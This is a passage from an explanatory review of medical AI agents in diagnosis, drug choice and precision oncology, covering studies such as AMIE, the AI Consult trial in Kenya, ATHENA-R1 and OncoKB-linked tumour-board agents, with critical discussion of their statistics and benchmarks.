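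MIMIC-IV is also open to any researcher who registers, and many published papers use it. Ferber and colleagues think it unlikely that the records were in the training data of MIRA's base models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, but they can't rule it out and suggest treating the scores as a possible upper bound. But both models date from 2024, and newer ones might do better. The code is public, so other groups can run MIRA on records that no model was trained on.

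### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of AMIE, which Google has also tested on managing disease over several visits. The study ran from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that supplied MIRA's cases. Adults with an urgent but non-emergency appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit, and the doctor received the transcript and a summary. The study had a single arm, with every patient using AMIE and no comparison group.

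Reports of the AMIE study mention both 100 and 98 patients because the safety result covers 100 finished chats, while the diagnostic comparison covers 98 patients. Of the 114 people who started a chat, 14 didn't finish. Seven had technical trouble or departed from the protocol, five ran into system failures, and two had problems that the study excluded, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health. Two of the 100 who finished then missed their appointments, so the researchers could not compare their diagnoses with AMIE's. One patient's symptoms had gone, and the other was outside Massachusetts on the day of her video visit.

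Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included that diagnosis or something very close to it in 88 of 98 cases (90%). The match was among the first three entries in 73 cases (75%) and in first place in 55 (56%). The 90% is not comparable with MIRA's 88%, because MIRA had to give a single diagnosis and had test results, while AMIE had only the conversation.

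In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, which is common for complaints that clear up on their own. AMIE was compared with a clinician's judgement in these cases. The clinician at the appointment had usually received AMIE's list, so some of the agreement may come from doctors adopting its suggestions. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in these cases than in the 46 with a confirming test, although the difference was not significant.

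Physicians who did not know the source of each plan rated AMIE and the doctors about equally on the quality of their diagnoses and on the safety and appropriateness of their plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), Google's own account, attributes this difference to the doctors' ability to examine the patient, read the record and draw on their knowledge of the clinic. The doctors could also read AMIE's transcript, so the study did not compare AMIE with unaided doctors. The study also had no control group, so, as the Google researchers acknowledge, it can't show how much AMIE improved on the usual appointment.

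Brodeur and colleagues used AMIE's running list of diagnoses to track how it revised them from turn to turn. When AMIE finished with the right diagnosis, it had often been close from the first exchange and improved as the chat went on, but further questions did not help in the cases it got wrong. Its confidence rose in both cases and was unrelated to accuracy, so a doctor reading the transcript can't use it to decide which lists to distrust. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

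### What zero stops in 100 conversations means

A physician watched every chat live through screen sharing and was told to stop it if the patient or others were at risk of harm, the chat caused serious distress, it could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to end it. The physicians never stopped a chat, but they spoke to patients three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

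The study recorded no stops in 100 chats, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If each chat independently has the same probability p of needing a stop, the chance of seeing none in 100 chats is (1 − p)^100. That chance is 37% if p is 1%, 13% if p is 2% and just under 5% if p is 3%. Since 5% is the conventional cut-off for calling a result too unlikely to be chance, the study makes rates much above 3% implausible.

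The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. After n cases without an event, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A stricter two-sided calculation, which Ferber and colleagues used for their zero counts, gives 3.6% for 100 chats. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period, and 3% of those would be about 44 patients. Showing that the rate was below one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 consecutive chats without a stop.

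The 3% limit applies only to patients like those in the study. Clinic staff had screened out emergencies, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Participants also needed a computer, and they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. They knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed what they typed. Halfway through, the team replaced the base model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow, so each version had only about 50 patients. For either version alone, the upper limit would be about 6%.

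The same arithmetic applies to MIRA's zero counts. There were no severe drug interactions in 56 patients, but the true rate could be as high as about 5%. MIRA missed none of the 38 patients who needed admission, but the true miss rate could be as high as nearly 8%. That limit is probably higher, because the team wrote those cases as variations on a few originals.

### AI Consult in 16 Kenyan clinics

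The strongest evidence about a diagnostic assistant in routine care comes from a randomised trial that measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested AI Consult in 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, provide the care there. AI Consult does much less by itself than MIRA. It automatically reads what the officer types and shows green for no concerns, yellow for minor ones or red for serious ones, with comments. The officer can ignore this feedback.

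The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Randomising the officers meant that none had to switch between working with the tool and without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Staff phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know the patient's group judged each reported event.

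Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. The raw and adjusted results differ in direction, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another had 90 with it and 585 without. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, the raw totals mix that difference with the tool's effect.

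The trial could reliably detect only a large benefit, a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a large improvement is unlikely but a small one is still possible.

The officers' recorded decisions did improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult, while the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. This fits an earlier study of about 40,000 visits by Penda Health and OpenAI, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025). That study found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool, according to *Kenya's AI Consult reduces errors in 20000 clinical encounters* (Shroff, 2025). The experts in the trial judged written notes, and officers could copy text from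 AI Consult into them, so part of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care.

Better diagnoses may have had little effect on outcomes partly because, as Agweyu and colleagues note, much of what happens to a patient depends on things outside the clinic, and Penda already audited its clinicians' work, which left less room to improve. How officers responded to warnings may also matter. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's choice unjustified in 716 cases. A more accurate model would not fix this by itself, since most of the advice was already good.

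The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths), and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues call the assistance safe in their summary but warn in their discussion that the lack of a difference between the groups does not show equal safety. Serious events are so rare in primary care that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no part in designing or analysing the trial.

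Fourteen days may also be too short to show some of the benefit. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and credited AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which she said she "would have missed on any other day". A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. Her account can't show what would have happened without the tool. But a child sent home with an unnoticed heart defect might well seem fine on the phone two weeks later, and the trial would have counted that visit as a success.

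## Choosing a treatment for one patient

Suppose the heart tracing shows that Ruth fainted because of second-degree AV block, in which some of the electrical signals from the upper chambers of the heart do not reach the lower ones. A cardiologist will treat the block, perhaps with a pacemaker. Ruth also has high blood pressure, and her doctor wants to know which drug she can safely take for it in the meantime. Dozens of drugs lower blood pressure, so an agent has to rule out those that could harm her and then choose among the rest.

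Two research systems with results from June 2026 choose treatments for individual patients. ATHENA-R1, from a team led at Harvard Medical School, searches drug labels and curated databases. A new version of Google's AMIE reads clinical guidelines and manages a patient over several visits.

### From a list of drugs to one prescription

An agent can work through the choice in six steps.

1. List the drugs approved for the condition.
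2. Remove any that the patient's other illnesses rule out.
3. Check the remaining drugs against the medicines the patient already takes.
4. Check age, pregnancy, and kidney and liver function, which can rule out a drug or change its dose.
5. Compare the drugs that are left.
6. Give the choice and the source for each exclusion, so that the prescriber can check it.

Ruth is 68, has type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 38, and takes ibuprofen for a sore knee. The list below starts with only four drugs to keep the example short.

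| Step | What the agent looks up | Result for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| List | Drugs for high blood pressure | Carvedilol, verapamil, lisinopril, amlodipine |
| Other illnesses | Contraindications on each label | Carvedilol and verapamil drop out because of the AV block |
| Other medicines | Interactions with ibuprofen | Ibuprofen with lisinopril can harm weak kidneys, so she should stop the ibuprofen |
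| Age, pregnancy, organs | Dosing and special populations | Lisinopril needs potassium and kidney tests; pregnancy does not arise |
| Compare | Guidelines for diabetes with kidney disease | Lisinopril is the better choice if her urine contains protein |
| Answer | – | Test the urine; lisinopril if there is protein, otherwise either drug |

The first four steps are lookups, and Ruth's doctor can check them by opening the drug labels. The FDA label for carvedilol, for instance, lists second- and third-degree AV block among its contraindications. Comparing suitable drugs is harder, because labels rarely show which one works better. For that, the agent needs a guideline or a trial and, in Ruth's case, a urine result that may not be in her record.

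*TxAgent* (Gao, Zhu et al., 2025) describes an agent that handled a similar patient. The agent searched for blood pressure drugs and found ten, a fraction of those available. It then searched for drugs contraindicated in AV block, found two of the ten among them, and returned the other eight with a summary of how they work but no comparison. The second search could miss drugs whose labels describe the same problem as heart block above first degree. A drug's absence from the results is therefore weaker evidence of safety than reading its label.

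Some questions need more than one drug label. One patient took Prozac for depression and was considering Xolremdi, a drug for a rare immune disorder. Xolremdi's label rules out combining it with drugs that the body clears through the enzyme CYP2D6, and TxAgent's next lookup showed that Prozac is one of them. Another patient, a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, needed a drug suitable for children. The first tool TxAgent tried returned nothing useful, so it searched for another, which confirmed that its candidate drug was suitable from the age of six.

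### How ATHENA-R1 learned to search

*An AI agent for treatment reasoning over a biomedical tool universe* (Gao, Noori and colleagues, 2026) describes ATHENA-R1, the successor to TxAgent. ATHENA-R1 is built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and has 212 tools. Most of them query FDA labels, for drugs approved since 1939, and curated databases such as Open Targets, which links diseases, genes and drugs. The tools cover approved uses, doses, interactions, side effects and use in groups such as children or pregnant women.

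A model with 212 tools still has to learn which one to call and how to use the result. Writing enough worked examples by hand would have taken too long, so the developers had other models generate them. For TxAgent, a system based on GPT-4o wrote questions and answers from drug labels and disease databases. A "solver" model then worked through each question with real tools, while a "helper" model that could see the correct answer gave it hints. The developers discarded solutions that had a wrong answer, repeated steps or an invented drug identifier, or that relied on the solver's general knowledge instead of a tool's output. This left 85,340 worked solutions containing 281,695 tool calls. The first stage of ATHENA-R1's training used a set of the same size, built in the same way.

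In the new second stage, ATHENA-R1 tried problems itself with the live tools, and a set of rules scored each attempt. The rules rewarded correct answers, valid formatting, gathering evidence, working in several steps, giving the tools grounded inputs, and avoiding repetition. Reinforcement learning then made the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

On a test of treatment choices, the base model scored 39.2%. The first training stage raised this to 66.5%, and the second raised it to 74.8%. The rewards trained the model to search well and to match the answer written for each question. They didn't depend on patient outcomes, since the questions came from documents.

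TxAgent also chose treatments more accurately when it could take more steps. When Gao and colleagues limited it to a single step, it chose the right treatment from a list in 73.5% of cases, compared with 86.8% with no limit. Most of the gain came within the first five steps.

### DrugPC and TreatmentPC

The two main tests are DrugPC, with 3,168 questions about drugs, and TreatmentPC, with 456 cases in which several drugs treat the disease but only one suits the patient. Both focus on drugs that the FDA approved in 2024, which the developers kept out of the training data. GPT-4o wrote the questions from label text, and people reviewed and corrected them. The tested model answers without seeing the options, of which there are usually four or five, and GPT-5 then matches its answer to one of them.

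| Model | DrugPC | TreatmentPC |
|---|---|---|
| ATHENA-R1 | 94.7% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5 | 76.9% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.8% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3 | 48.7% | 39.2% |

The DrugPC questions were about new drugs, and ATHENA-R1 could look up their labels while the other models answered from memory. Part of ATHENA-R1's lead therefore comes from access to the labels, although GPT-5 did no better on TreatmentPC when given the same tools.

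The marking method also affects the scores. ATHENA-R1 scored 82.9% on TreatmentPC when GPT-5 matched its answers to the options, but 74.8% when ATHENA-R1 did the matching itself, a net change of about 37 cases out of 456. GPT-5 may be better at recognising a correct answer in loose wording, or it may accept vague answers too readily, and the scores don't show which. Gao and colleagues point out that 74.8% is still above GPT-5's 72.2%, but that lead is about 12 cases and could easily be due to chance.

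The lower score also makes it harder to see progress since 2025. TxAgent scored 75.0% on the same test when it matched its own answers to the options, so the two generations are level under the same kind of marking. Some of the comparisons may mix marking methods. In the 2026 paper, GPT-5 marks every rival model's answers, but the scores for DeepSeek-R1 and ToolACE-8B, a small tool-using model, are identical to those from 2025, when each model matched its own answers.

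Some questions have a debatable answer key. In one sample question, a 60-year-old woman has had a heart attack, has high blood pressure and takes a beta-blocker, and the model has to pick the best drug to add. The expected answer is ramipril, which is labeled for lowering the risk of heart attack and stroke in people like her. Aspirin is marked wrong, though a cardiologist would normally want her on it too, and would first ask why she wasn't taking it. Ramipril is the single correct answer only if the choice is based on the drug's label.

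A model can choose the right answer without identifying the drug in question. TxAgent's developers tested it on 626 questions in which they replaced the drug's name with a description. It chose the right option in 90.4% of them, but it both identified the drug and chose the right option in only 56.5%.

### Ratings from rare-disease experts and physicians

To test answers to less clear-cut questions, Gao and colleagues recruited experts from 28 rare-disease organisations, including clinicians, researchers and patient advocates. For each case, an expert saw two answers side by side without knowing which model wrote them. Twenty-three experts assessed 110 responses on eight criteria.

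The evaluators preferred ATHENA-R1 most often for how easily they could follow its reasoning (95.5% of comparisons) and how helpful its explanation was (94.5%). Their preference was weaker on substance. For accuracy, they preferred ATHENA-R1 in 58.2% of comparisons and called 18.2% a tie. Its lowest rating, 3.76 out of 5, was for the possibility of harm.

The comparison was easy for ATHENA-R1 because the other answer usually came from Qwen3-8B, the base model without the added training. The result shows what the training and tools added to this small model, but gives little indication of how ATHENA-R1 would compare with the best models available. Its answers may also have been recognizable with the names hidden, because an answer built from label lookups looks different from one without them.

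Three physicians then rated ATHENA-R1's answers to three questions about real hospital patients. Every rating for "task success" was at least 4 out of 5, although one of the answers contained a serious error.

ATHENA-R1 had to choose a beta-blocker for a 51-year-old woman with severe asthma who had just had a heart attack. Beta-blockers can narrow the airways, and some do so more than others. ATHENA-R1 correctly ruled out propranolol, then recommended metoprolol, bisoprolol or carvedilol as having favourable profiles in asthma. But the FDA label for carvedilol lists bronchial asthma as a contraindication. Like propranolol, carvedilol blocks the receptors that help keep the airways open, whereas metoprolol and bisoprolol act mainly on the heart. The review that Gao and colleagues cite in support covers only heart-selective drugs.

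Two of the physicians rated this answer highly, with averages of 4.75 and 4.38 across the eight criteria, and the third gave it 2.17. Gao and colleagues link such disagreements to cases in which guidelines don't endorse a single treatment. That may explain some of the spread, but carvedilol's label clearly ruled it out for this patient, and the agent recommended it despite being trained on labels. A fixed final check of every recommended drug against every illness in the record would have caught the mistake without a language model.

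### What drug labels leave out

A drug label gives one drug's approved uses, doses and known dangers, and usually summarizes the trials that led to its approval. This information is well suited to ruling drugs out. It is much less useful for comparing the drugs that remain, because many of those trials tested the drug against a placebo rather than its competitors.

In another of the hospital cases, ATHENA-R1 was asked which ACE inhibitor (a class of blood pressure drug) a man with heart failure and weakened kidneys could take after bypass surgery. It chose enalapril over lisinopril, which he had been taking before, on the grounds that enalapril's effects on kidney tests are reversible and that reports of kidney trouble and high potassium are more common with lisinopril. But the two drugs are closely related, and both can cause these problems. A drug can collect more reports because more people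 take it or because its label lists side effects in more detail. To show that one is safer, researchers would need to compare similar patients on each drug. The three physicians' average scores for this answer were between 3.38 and 3.50.

The tests reflect the same sources. Only 146 of DrugPC's 3,168 questions (about 5%) concern clinical studies, while 203 concern storage and supply. A high score therefore shows that an agent can find and apply what is on a label, but shows little about whether it can judge how much better one treatment is than another.

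Experimental drugs have no FDA label, and labels don't list uses that doctors have adopted without FDA approval, which are common in cancer and in children. Trials that a company never published are also missing, unless the FDA's summary includes them. The tool library has some search and publication tools, and Open Targets covers drugs still in trials, so ATHENA-R1 may find some information on these subjects. But the training questions about treatments rely heavily on labels, and the benchmarks test little else. ATHENA-R1's scores therefore don't cover questions such as whether an unapproved drug might help Ruth.

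Drug labels can also make a model too cautious. In one sample case, a 12-year-old boy has alopecia areata, which causes patchy hair loss. The answer key rules out triamcinolone, a steroid, because its label describes hormonal side effects in children. DeepSeek-R1 called it acceptable because doctors usually inject it into the skin or apply it there, so little reaches the rest of the body. Gao and colleagues treat this as a hallucination. However, the label's warning doesn't prohibit the drug, and dermatologists do use local steroid injections for this condition in older children.

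### Predicting side effects in 5.4 million records

In one experiment, Gao and colleagues used ATHENA-R1 to predict side effects rather than choose a treatment. They gave it combinations of a disease, a second illness and a drug, and asked which side effects the full combination might cause that none of the three would cause alone. A clinician and an LLM screened the predictions, favouring those with little existing evidence. The researchers then tested six of the predictions in the records of 5.4 million patients of Clalit Health Services in Israel.

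The analysis adjusted for age, sex, socioeconomic status and use of outpatient care. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The reported odds ratios of 1.48 to 1.84 cover only the three predictions that reached statistical significance.

| Patients with | Drug | Predicted problem | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure and gout | Beta-blocker | Acute kidney failure | 1.84 (1.69–2.00) |
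| High blood pressure and gout | Beta-blocker | High potassium | 1.78 (1.59–2.00) |
| Diabetes and ischaemic heart disease | DPP-4 inhibitor (a diabetes drug) | Liver cancer | 1.48 (1.17–1.88) |
| High blood pressure and gout | Diuretic | Squamous cell carcinoma | 1.08 (0.66–1.78) |
| High cholesterol and an underactive thyroid | Statin | Liver failure | 1.04 (0.68–1.58) |
| Diabetes and chronic kidney disease | Metformin | Respiratory failure | 1.00 (0.92–1.07) |

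Three out of six is a reasonable success rate for predictions chosen because little was known about them. But the two strongest results concern the same patients and the same drug, and they may be a single finding because failing kidneys raise potassium.

These associations may also not be caused by the drug. People with gout often have weak kidneys, and doctors may prescribe beta-blockers more often to sicker patients. The analysis did not adjust for kidney function, which Gao and colleagues name as a likely source of bias. In their checks, the method recovered known side effects, such as high potassium from ACE inhibitors in kidney disease, and found no effect on conditions unrelated to the drugs. The check on unrelated conditions can't rule out this bias, though, because weak kidneys wouldn't affect those conditions much. Pooled randomised trials have shown no clear increase in liver cancer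 with DPP-4 inhibitors.

Gao and colleagues present the results as support for hypotheses, not proof of cause. A doctor shouldn't change Ruth's treatment because of them, but a drug-safety researcher might want to study the beta-blocker result more closely.

### AMIE over three visits

Treatment rarely ends with one prescription. If Ruth starts lisinopril, someone has to look at her next potassium result and decide whether to raise the dose, stop the drug or add another. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) extended AMIE to these follow-up decisions. The paper appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, but the design and figures below come from the preprint, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025).

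The system has two agents because a chat needs quick replies and a good plan takes longer. The dialogue agent talks to the patient and keeps a summary of all the visits. In the background, a management agent reads guidelines and writes the plan, which the dialogue agent uses to decide what to ask or explain next.

The management agent searches 627 documents from two British sources, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and BMJ Best Practice. It writes up to five search queries, picks about six guidelines and reads them in full. It then drafts four plans and merges them into one, with a reference for each recommendation. The designers aimed for it to finish within a minute. Reading several guidelines together is useful for a patient like Ruth, because separate guidelines may cover her diabetes, kidneys and blood pressure.

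The researchers compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians from India and Canada in 100 invented cases. Trained actors played the patients by text chat, with three visits per case. They completed every case once with AMIE and once with a physician. The physicians could consult the same guidelines as AMIE. Specialists judged the plans without knowing who had written them.

| Share of plans that specialists approved, AMIE against physicians | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
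|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments precise enough | 94% v 67% | 90% v 70% | 91% v 70% |
| Treatments in line with guidelines | 89% v 75% | 91% v 76% | 93% v 81% |
| Tests precise enough | 91% v 91% | 99% v 84% | 100% v 88% |

A plan is "precise" here if it gives details such as the drug, dose, route and duration, rather than just recommending an antibiotic. AMIE scored higher than the physicians on overall appropriateness at the first visit (88% against 74%), but the difference was not significant at later visits. The physicians were slightly better at avoiding inappropriate tests at the second and third visits, though the difference could be chance.

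Palepu and colleagues call AMIE "non-inferior" to the physicians overall. In most trials, this means that researchers decided beforehand how much worse a new treatment could acceptably be, then showed that it stayed within that margin. The preprint's statistical methods don't set a margin but test for differences on 15 measures, and the physicians were not significantly better on any of them. That is good evidence that AMIE was not far behind in these cases, but "non-inferior" suggests a stricter test.

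The reported p-values also need care. According to the *Peer Review File* (2026), a referee questioned a result in which 100% against 98% was reported as highly significant. With 100 paired cases, a difference of two cases is too small to be highly significant.

#### A harder test of drug knowledge

The team also wrote a test called RxQA, with 600 multiple-choice questions from American and British drug references. With the references available, AMIE scored 73.8% on the easier questions and 57.9% on the harder ones, while physicians scored 67.4% and 47.8%. Only the difference on the harder questions was significant.

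These scores are far below ATHENA-R1's 94.7% on DrugPC, although both tests use questions drawn from drug references and let the agent look things up. Question selection probably explains much of the gap. RxQA includes only questions that Google's Gemini model answered correctly with the drug's label and incorrectly without it. A score on either test is, by itself, weak evidence of how often an agent would be right on a ward.

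Gemini also drafted the RxQA questions, and AMIE runs on Gemini. One referee asked whether this favoured AMIE. Pharmacists revised every question, which reduces the concern but doesn't remove it.

### What scoring against guidelines rewards and misses

The researchers built each AMIE case around a known diagnosis, a NICE guideline and a BMJ guideline, and wrote a reference plan that followed them. The relevant documents were among the 627 that AMIE could search, so a system that finds the right document quickly and copies its details into a plan will do well on this test.

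That ability is useful because doctors don't have time to read six guidelines of 30 to 50 pages during an appointment, and Palepu and colleagues cite evidence that following guidelines can improve care. A clinic could also replace the British documents with its own or the World Health Organization's without retraining the model.

But guideline scores may have put the physicians at a disadvantage, because they came from India and Canada and the guidelines were British. A referee asked whether they would have done better against the guidelines they normally use. Another referee read some of the physicians' conversations and thought one doctor had reached a conclusion in a rheumatoid arthritis case without asking enough questions. If the physicians were weaker than usual, matching them is less impressive. The same referee tried AMIE and found it slow, with many questions that did little to narrow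 down the diagnosis.

Good doctors also depart from guidelines, and Palepu and colleagues acknowledge that experienced clinicians do so more often than novices. Ruth may refuse a drug that makes her cough, or live too far from a laboratory for frequent blood tests, so the best plan for her may differ from the recommended one. The study partly allowed for this by asking AMIE and the physicians to explain any deliberate departures and having specialists rate how well each plan weighed the patient's preferences. The rating scale for those qualities was new, and nobody had validated it outside the study. On that scale, about half the comparisons ended in a tie, and AMIE won most of the rest.

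A precise recommendation can also be wrong, and an exact dose of the wrong drug is more dangerous than a vague suggestion because someone can act on it at once. In practice, drug-ordering software often fills in standard doses, which would help doctors with what they did worst on here.

The largest gap is that the case writers scripted what happened between visits, including each patient's test results and response to treatment. If AMIE or a physician chose a poor drug at the first visit, the actor did not return sicker because of it. The study could therefore show whether a plan looked right to a specialist who knew the full case, but not whether it worked. Google has since launched a nationwide study of AI in real virtual care (Schaekermann, 2026, *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health*).

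## Precision oncology: from tumour data to a treatment proposal

The choice of Ruth's blood pressure drug depended on her kidneys and heart, and the choice of a cancer drug can also depend on the tumour's DNA. Suppose Tomas, another invented patient, is 61 and has bowel cancer that has spread to his liver, and chemotherapy has stopped working. His hospital has slides of the tumour tissue, a series of scans and a list of mutations from sequencing its DNA. Precision oncology means using such data to choose a treatment that suits his tumour.

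His doctors look for biomarkers, which are measurable features that help predict how a disease will develop or respond to a drug. Some biomarkers are single mutations. Others, such as microsatellite instability (MSI), describe the tumour as a whole. Microsatellites are short, repeated stretches of DNA, and their length changes when a cell can't repair its copying errors. Tumours with many such changes often respond to immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that free the immune system to attack the cancer.

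A tumour board, a meeting of specialists who review a case together, then agrees on a proposal. According to *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, ordinary boards choose among established kinds of treatment, while molecular tumour boards mainly interpret genetic data to match patients with targeted drugs or trials. The members include oncologists, pathologists and geneticists. They often return to a case when new data arrive, according to *MTBBench* (2025), a test for AI models that simulates their work.

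Most patients who reach a molecular tumour board do not receive a treatment it proposed. Scheiter, Mellin and colleagues (2026), in *Supplementary biomarker testing in molecular tumor boards increases actionable therapy recommendations*, followed 658 patients at a hospital in Regensburg, Germany, most of whom had few standard options left. The board recommended a therapy for 329 of them, and doctors carried out 100 of those recommendations. The cancer shrank or stopped growing in 45% of the 64 patients whose response doctors could assess.

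### How a knowledge base grades a variant

A sequencing report can list many variants, or changes in the DNA, and most of them don't point to a drug, so boards look them up in curated databases. The most relevant one here is OncoKB, run by Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Its curators read guidelines, conference reports and papers, and a committee of the centre's physicians oversees the grades. If the experts can't agree on a change of grade, OncoKB rejects it, according to the FDA's *Genetic Database Recognition Decision Summary for OncoKB*.

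| Level | Evidence that the biomarker predicts a response |
|---|---|
| 1 | The FDA recognises it for an approved drug in this cancer |
| 2 | Professional guidelines recommend it for an approved drug in this cancer |
| 3A | Compelling clinical evidence in this cancer |
| 3B | Standard or experimental use in a different cancer |
| 4 | Compelling biological evidence |

Researchers usually call levels 1, 2 and 3A actionable, as *Genomic characterization and immunotherapy for microsatellite instability-high in cholangiocarcinoma* notes.

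OncoKB assigns levels to combinations of variant, cancer and drug. Suppose Tomas's tumour has KRAS G12C, a mutation in a gene that controls cell growth. OncoKB's *Data Release v4.18* (2024) moved the drug pair adagrasib and cetuximab to level 1 for this mutation in colorectal cancer, after the FDA approved it. The same mutation reached only level 2 in bile duct cancer. The release also lists cetuximab alone under R1, a grade for resistance, in colorectal cancer with this mutation. An agent that looked up the mutation but ignored the cancer or the drug combination could therefore recommend a drug that won't work for Tomas.

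Grades also change quickly. OncoKB's *Data Release v4.25* (2025) reported 56 newly added treatments across the levels. The earlier *Data Release v4.20* removed a level 4 entry because the drug's developer had stopped work on it. An agent needs to query the current database and record the date, since the grade its base model learned in training may be outdated.

The FDA's recognition of OncoKB covers only its list of mutations by cancer type and their FDA levels, not its information on which drugs to use.

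### The 2025 agent, step by step

In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4 to OncoKB and to tools for reading images. GPT-4 coordinates the work, and other software makes the specialised measurements. The agent is older than MIRA, which comes from the same research group.

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the patient and a question with several parts.
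2. It chooses tools, up to ten at a time. For a scan, it can ask a vision model to write a radiology report. It can also use MedSAM, a program that outlines a tumour so that software can measure its area, and a calculator to compare two dates.
3. It can send data from tissue slides to three classifiers, which predict MSI and mutations in the genes KRAS and BRAF. Each classifier returns a yes or no with a probability.
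4. It can look up a mutation in OncoKB, which returns drugs with their evidence levels, and search PubMed or Google.
5. The system splits the question into as many as 12 narrower ones and finds passages for each in about 6,800 medical documents, including guidelines. GPT-4 chooses the tools, but this search always runs.
6. GPT-4 writes an answer with citations and compares its statements with the cited passages.

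For patient X, the agent outlined the tumour on successive scans and calculated that it had grown by a factor of 3.89. It also looked up two genetic changes in OncoKB and searched the literature. In this case and one other, the mutations in the patient's description conflicted with the classifier's prediction. The agent pointed out the conflict, recommended genetic confirmation and set out treatments for the possible results. That was the right response, because a classifier only infers a mutation from how the tissue looks. In both cases, however, the researchers had prompted the agent to use the tools.

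#### What the percentages count

The study used 20 fictional patients, mostly with cancers of the digestive system. The published percentages are not multiples of five, so they can't be shares of 20 patients. The full paper gives the denominators.

| Result | Count | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| 87.5% correct tool use | 56 of 64 | Tool calls that the cases required |
| 91.0% correct conclusions | 223 of 245 | Separate statements in the answers |
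| 75.5% correct citations | 194 of 257 | Citations |
| 87.2% complete answers | 95 of 109 | Points that experts expected to see |
| 30.3% for GPT-4 alone | 33 of 109 | The same expected points |

The 91.0% is the share of statements that were correct, by the paper's own counts, though its abstract wrongly describes it as correct conclusions "of cases". Of the other 22 statements, 16 were errors and 6 were considered potentially harmful by the reviewers, a category that includes advice to use an unsuitable treatment. That is more than one faulty statement per patient on average. Of the citations that failed, 59 were irrelevant to the statement they were cited for and 4 contradicted it.

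The jump from 30.3% to 87.2% mainly shows the value of access to data. Many of the expected points depended on whether a tumour had grown, and GPT-4 alone had no tool for measuring growth. The study doesn't show how the agent would compare with a doctor who had the same scans and guidelines, because no doctors were tested for comparison.

The test conditions were also favourable. A radiologist on the team had chosen one or two image slices for most patients, so the agent never searched a whole scan. The tissue slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive that also supplied the classifiers' training data. Ferber and colleagues ran each case once, but if GPT-4 refused to answer, they discarded the run and started again. They call the work a proof of concept.

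In May 2026, the review *Precision oncology* still counted this as the only direct evidence for a truly autonomous agent in oncology, although the technology has changed a good deal since Ferber and colleagues ran their tests. When they replaced GPT-4 with two open models, Llama 3 completed 39% of the required tool calls and Mixtral 8%. Hospitals often prefer open models because they can run them without sending patient data to an outside company, and by 2026 a system built on an open model was handling real cases.

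### Tumour-board assistants on real cases

*Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) describes HemaGuide, an agent for blood cancers developed at Heidelberg. It turns a patient's documents into a structured summary and then picks one of three routes. The guideline route follows decision flowcharts, the advanced route searches more than 2,000 past tumour board cases for similar patients, and the molecular route interprets mutations. HemaGuide typically takes 39 seconds on a single desktop computer.

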